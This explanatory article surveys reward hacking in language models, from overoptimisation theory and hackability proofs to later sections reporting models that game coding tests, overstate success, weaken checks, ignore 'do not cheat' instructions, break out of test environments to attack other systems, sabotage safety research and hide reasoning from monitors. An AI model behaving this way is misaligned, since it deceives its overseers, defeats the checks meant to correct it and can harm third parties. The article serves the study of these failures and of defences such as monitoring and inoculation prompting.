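Another approach is to stop often, collect new comparisons on the chatbot's latest answers, train a new reward model and continue. If α and β stay the same and distances add up, covering a distance *d* in *k* equal rounds instead of one raises the final gold score by β*d* log *k*. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and *d* = 4, a single round gives a gold score of 1.23, while four rounds of distance 1 give 4. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions, and the formula can't hold as the rounds become arbitrarily small.

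### Better scorers

More data improves results only slowly. Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for this effect, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If the reward model learns from *M* comparisons and the KL divergence may not exceed *K*, the greatest achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of log *M* or of *K*, whichever is smaller. When data is the limiting factor, going from 600 comparisons to 360,000 raises that gain by only about 41%. The limit *K* should therefore also grow only with the logarithm of *M*.

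Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule fitted the peak gold scores closely, even when noise had reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, a curve proportional to log *M* fitted about equally well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The experiments used no human judgements and imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting answers from an existing chatbot, so the rule still needs testing in full training.

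Their proof also contains a case in which maximising a proxy is harmless. Suppose a scorer gives each answer exactly its expected true value, given all the comparisons. These scores are already discounted for uncertainty, as the appraisal scores were when the firm halved them. Choosing the highest score then also gives the highest expected value, and further optimisation can't lower it. Reward models trained in the usual way don't have this guarantee.

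Reward models still make systematic mistakes. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight publicly available ones on pairs containing a good answer and an answer designed to exploit the scorer. On average, they scored the good answer higher 68–84% of the time. On pairs that tested whether removing hedges would raise the score, one model scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance. A reward model with 20 billion parameters did worse than several smaller ones, so size alone does not prevent these mistakes, although Gao and colleagues found that greater size helped when everything else was equal.

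A developer can also combine several reward models, for example by using the lowest of their scores. If one model gives a bad answer 9 out of 10 and two others give it 3, the answer scores 3. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) presents this as a remedy when a larger reward model is not feasible. But reward models trained on similar data may share a flaw, and a later paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, says in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

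### When the score leaves something out

A reward can also do harm by leaving out something important, even if its measurements are accurate. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several things and an agent whose score includes only some of them. The person wants more of each thing, but resources are limited. The agent keeps raising its score towards the highest value it can reach.

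Suppose the recruitment agent has 100 hours a week to divide between arranging placements and checking that jobs suit the candidates. If it spends *h* hours on placements, the value to the firm is √*h* + √(100 − *h*), so each extra hour on either task adds less than the one before. The agent starts with 20 hours on placements, for a value of 13.4. Its score depends only on placements, so it keeps moving hours from checking to placements. The value rises to 14.1 at 50 hours, falls back to 13.4 at 80, and drops to 10 at 100.

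By the theorem, maximising a fixed score that omits something will eventually push the true value below any given level if two conditions hold. First, moving too far in any direction must be impossible or undesirable, which is typical when returns diminish or costs rise. Second, something the score omits must be able to get bad enough to cause such a loss. In the example, the loss stops at 10 because checking can't fall below zero hours. It would be unlimited only if neglecting the candidates could do unlimited damage.

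Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe cases where the agent is guaranteed to help. If it must leave everything outside its score unchanged, and the score values the rest correctly, every increase in the score is a real gain. This is hard to arrange because nobody can list everything the agent should leave alone. The person can instead regularly update the score to include what currently matters most. This guarantees improvement if the agent wastes no resources and changes things slowly enough for the person to keep up. If the agent might waste resources, the only safe instruction in the worst case is to switch off immediately.

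Some of these assumptions fit real training poorly. Developers stop long before the score reaches its maximum, and they replace their reward models. People who compare two answers also react to everything they notice, so a reward model usually reflects many qualities at least a little. But they can't notice some qualities, such as whether advice will still look good in a year, and those omissions are closer to the ones in the theorem.

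Maier and colleagues add that training never maximises its score perfectly, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and the search for better versions is imperfect. This may prevent the theorem's worst outcome, but it also means a trained system can end up optimising for something slightly different from the score.

### Can a proxy be impossible to hack?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues ask whether a proxy can be safe to maximise no matter how hard an agent tries. They call a proxy *hackable* if it ranks one possible behaviour above another when the true goal ranks them the other way round, and *unhackable* otherwise.

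In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. A score that counts the attic and bedroom is unhackable, at least if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. A higher score then means that the robot cleans at least one more counted room, and skipping the kitchen can at most cancel out that gain.

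This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, on 60% of days. Its average score and true value are both 0.6. Another cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on half of days. Its average score is lower, at 0.5, even though its true value is higher, at 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. When an agent can vary its behaviour continuously, for example by adjusting probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every behaviour exactly as the true goal does, or if either the proxy or the goal ranks all behaviours equally. When the agent has only a limited list of behaviours, a useful unhackable proxy can exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the conditions for this second result. The original conditions failed when there were only two behaviours, because a proxy can then only match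 the goal's ranking, reverse it or rank the two equally, and none of these is a useful simplification.

Language models choose words according to probabilities that training adjusts continuously, so the pessimistic result is the relevant one for them. However, it uses a very strict standard, under which a proxy counts as hackable if it ranks even one pair of behaviours in the wrong order, however slight the difference and however unlikely training is to find either of them. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built imperfect rewards for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

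*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition. It starts with a proxy that correlates with the true goal under the system's original behaviour, and counts an outcome as reward hacking only if optimisation makes the system do worse on the true goal than it did originally. In the table of invented gold scores, choosing from 60,000 answers is overoptimisation but not reward hacking in this sense, because 0.66 is still above the starting score of zero. This definition makes safety guarantees easier to achieve. For example, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that its corrected rewards are not hackable by this standard.

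### Reward hacking by recent models

Developers now train agents on programming tasks with automatic tests, and recent agents can exploit those tests in ways that the chatbots of 2022 could not. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found such behaviour in OpenAI's o3 model. METR first inspected runs with suspiciously high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found hacking. It found many more cases in the second step, because many attempts at hacking had failed and so had not raised the score.

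A year later, reward hacking made it hard to measure how capable a model was. METR's main measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested with the same basic software. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that described an expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating attempts.

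| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. OpenAI had the right to approve the report before publication, but METR said it changed no conclusions as a result. R&D World reported that OpenAI itself acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks.

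The same problem affects coding benchmarks. In June 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at programming problems. According to Rogero, the auditor judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from retrieving a known answer. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) used new problems and a better-protected test environment to try to prevent this. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, first by looking for the official correction in the project's history and then in less obvious places. These searches were concentrated on the hardest problems. The study included no GPT or Qwen models.

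Other tests found much less hacking. In Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), hacking rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two Claude models completed 86% and 88% of the tasks, so they did well without hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 won often and rarely exploited them.

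But a model's behaviour on one test did not predict its behaviour on another. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to a model that scored 0% on Thaman's benchmark, tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a different coding test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues against pooling rates from different tests, because tests differ in how many loopholes they have and how they define an exploit.

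The evidence on whether more capable models hack more is also mixed. Rogero reports that Cursor found they generally did, except among GPT models, while on a benchmark called SpecBench, they hacked less. Comparing two DeepSeek models gives a clearer hint about the effect of training. On Thaman's benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 hacked in 0.6% of cases, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning, hacked in 13.9%. This fits the idea that training on scores strengthens hacking, but it is only one pair of models.

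Reward hacking also affects ordinary users. The research group Transluce searched real coding sessions for cases where AI agents had overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It rated the behaviour as severe in nearly 2% of the sessions.

### Tests that only cheating can pass

It is often hard to tell an unusual solution from a hack. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, removes the ambiguity by changing programming tasks, for example by making the tests contradict the written instructions, so that a model can pass only by cheating. Leading models often cheated, and stronger ones generally did so more, though Rogero notes that Claude models were an exception.

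Such tests also show whether telling a model not to cheat helps. The table gives Anthropic's published hacking rates for two of its models, as summarised in the digest *Reward Hacking*. In the computer-use tasks, the model operated a graphical interface.

| Impossible task | Model | Ordinary instructions | Told not to hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
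| Computer use | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Computer use | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The instruction substantially reduced hacking by Mythos Preview, the more recent model. With the instruction, Opus 4.6 hacked only slightly less often in the coding tasks and more often in the computer-use tasks.

METR had found even less benefit in 2025. On one task, o3 hacked in 80% of runs, both with the original instructions and when METR added "Please do not cheat." The rate was 95% when METR asked it to use only methods the designer likely intended. It was 70% when METR asked it not to "reward hack", and also when METR included a story about how the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease. If METR made only about 20 runs for each instruction, as the round percentages suggest, most of these differences could be chance. Even so, the 80% rate after "Please do not cheat"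 leaves little doubt that o3 could ignore that request.

### What else a model learns when it learns to hack

A model that learns to fool a coding test may also learn to misbehave in other ways. In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that had learned to hack in the company's own training environments. According to Rogero, learning to hack greatly increased other bad behaviour, including deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human preferences removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks, so testers who only chatted with such a model could have missed it.

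In a larger 2026 experiment, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models in 80 environments that they knew were vulnerable to reward hacking. In simulations based on real incidents, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems to steal an answer key. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. This comparison makes reward hacking a plausible cause, but because the researchers chose vulnerable environments, the experiment does not show how often ordinary training has this effect.

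The two studies differ about what the models learned. The earlier one found sabotage of safety research, while the later one found neither sabotage of research nor attempts at self-preservation. In the later study, the model also behaved well when there was no clear grader to satisfy, and Qi and colleagues conclude that it was pursuing reward on the task at hand. Other evidence is consistent with this conclusion. OpenAI and Apollo Research gave o3 conflicting information about what people wanted and what the grading program would reward, and Rogero reports that o3 increasingly favoured the grader as its training progressed.

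In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests. Anthropic has also had cybersecurity incidents during testing, and said that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests that have no legitimate solution, much like those in ImpossibleBench.

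### Remedies for agents that hack

Rogero finds general agreement that removing loopholes reduces hacking, but some loopholes always remain. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked some of the commands that its agents used to look up answers online, the agents tried others. *Coding or Cheating?* found a similar escalation even in its protected environment, and interprets it as a habit left over from training environments that did leak the answers. If this is right, developers need to fix their training environments, because better tests afterwards will only reveal the problem.

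*Inoculation prompting* is meant to limit what a model learns from any hacking that gets through. During training, the developer tells the model that hacking is allowed. A model that hacks is then following its instructions, so training is less likely to strengthen a general tendency to break rules. Developers can also still see where their tests are weak. Anthropic's 2025 study found that the method greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, but its researchers recommended it only as one safeguard among several.

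A follow-up by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute found much less clear evidence. A reader noticed that the instruction inviting the model to hack produced the highest average rate of misalignment, the opposite of Anthropic's result. The researchers agreed that the low rates and wide margins of error made it hard to conclude much either way.

The text a model is trained on may also affect how often it hacks its reward. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* reports preliminary experiments in which Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. Hacking became more or less common depending on how the documents described the model's tendencies.

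Developers can also monitor the notes that many models write while working on a problem. In 72% of the hacking episodes on Thaman's benchmark, the model's notes included an explicit rationale for the exploit, so a second AI system that reads the notes can catch many cases. But if developers penalise the model whenever the monitor flags something suspicious, they create another proxy. Rogero cites work by Baker and colleagues in which models penalised in this way learned to hide their reasoning and continued to hack.

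METR found it reassuring that OpenAI did not train GPT-5.6 Sol against its notes, and that the model's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see. It said it could become more concerned if future models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.
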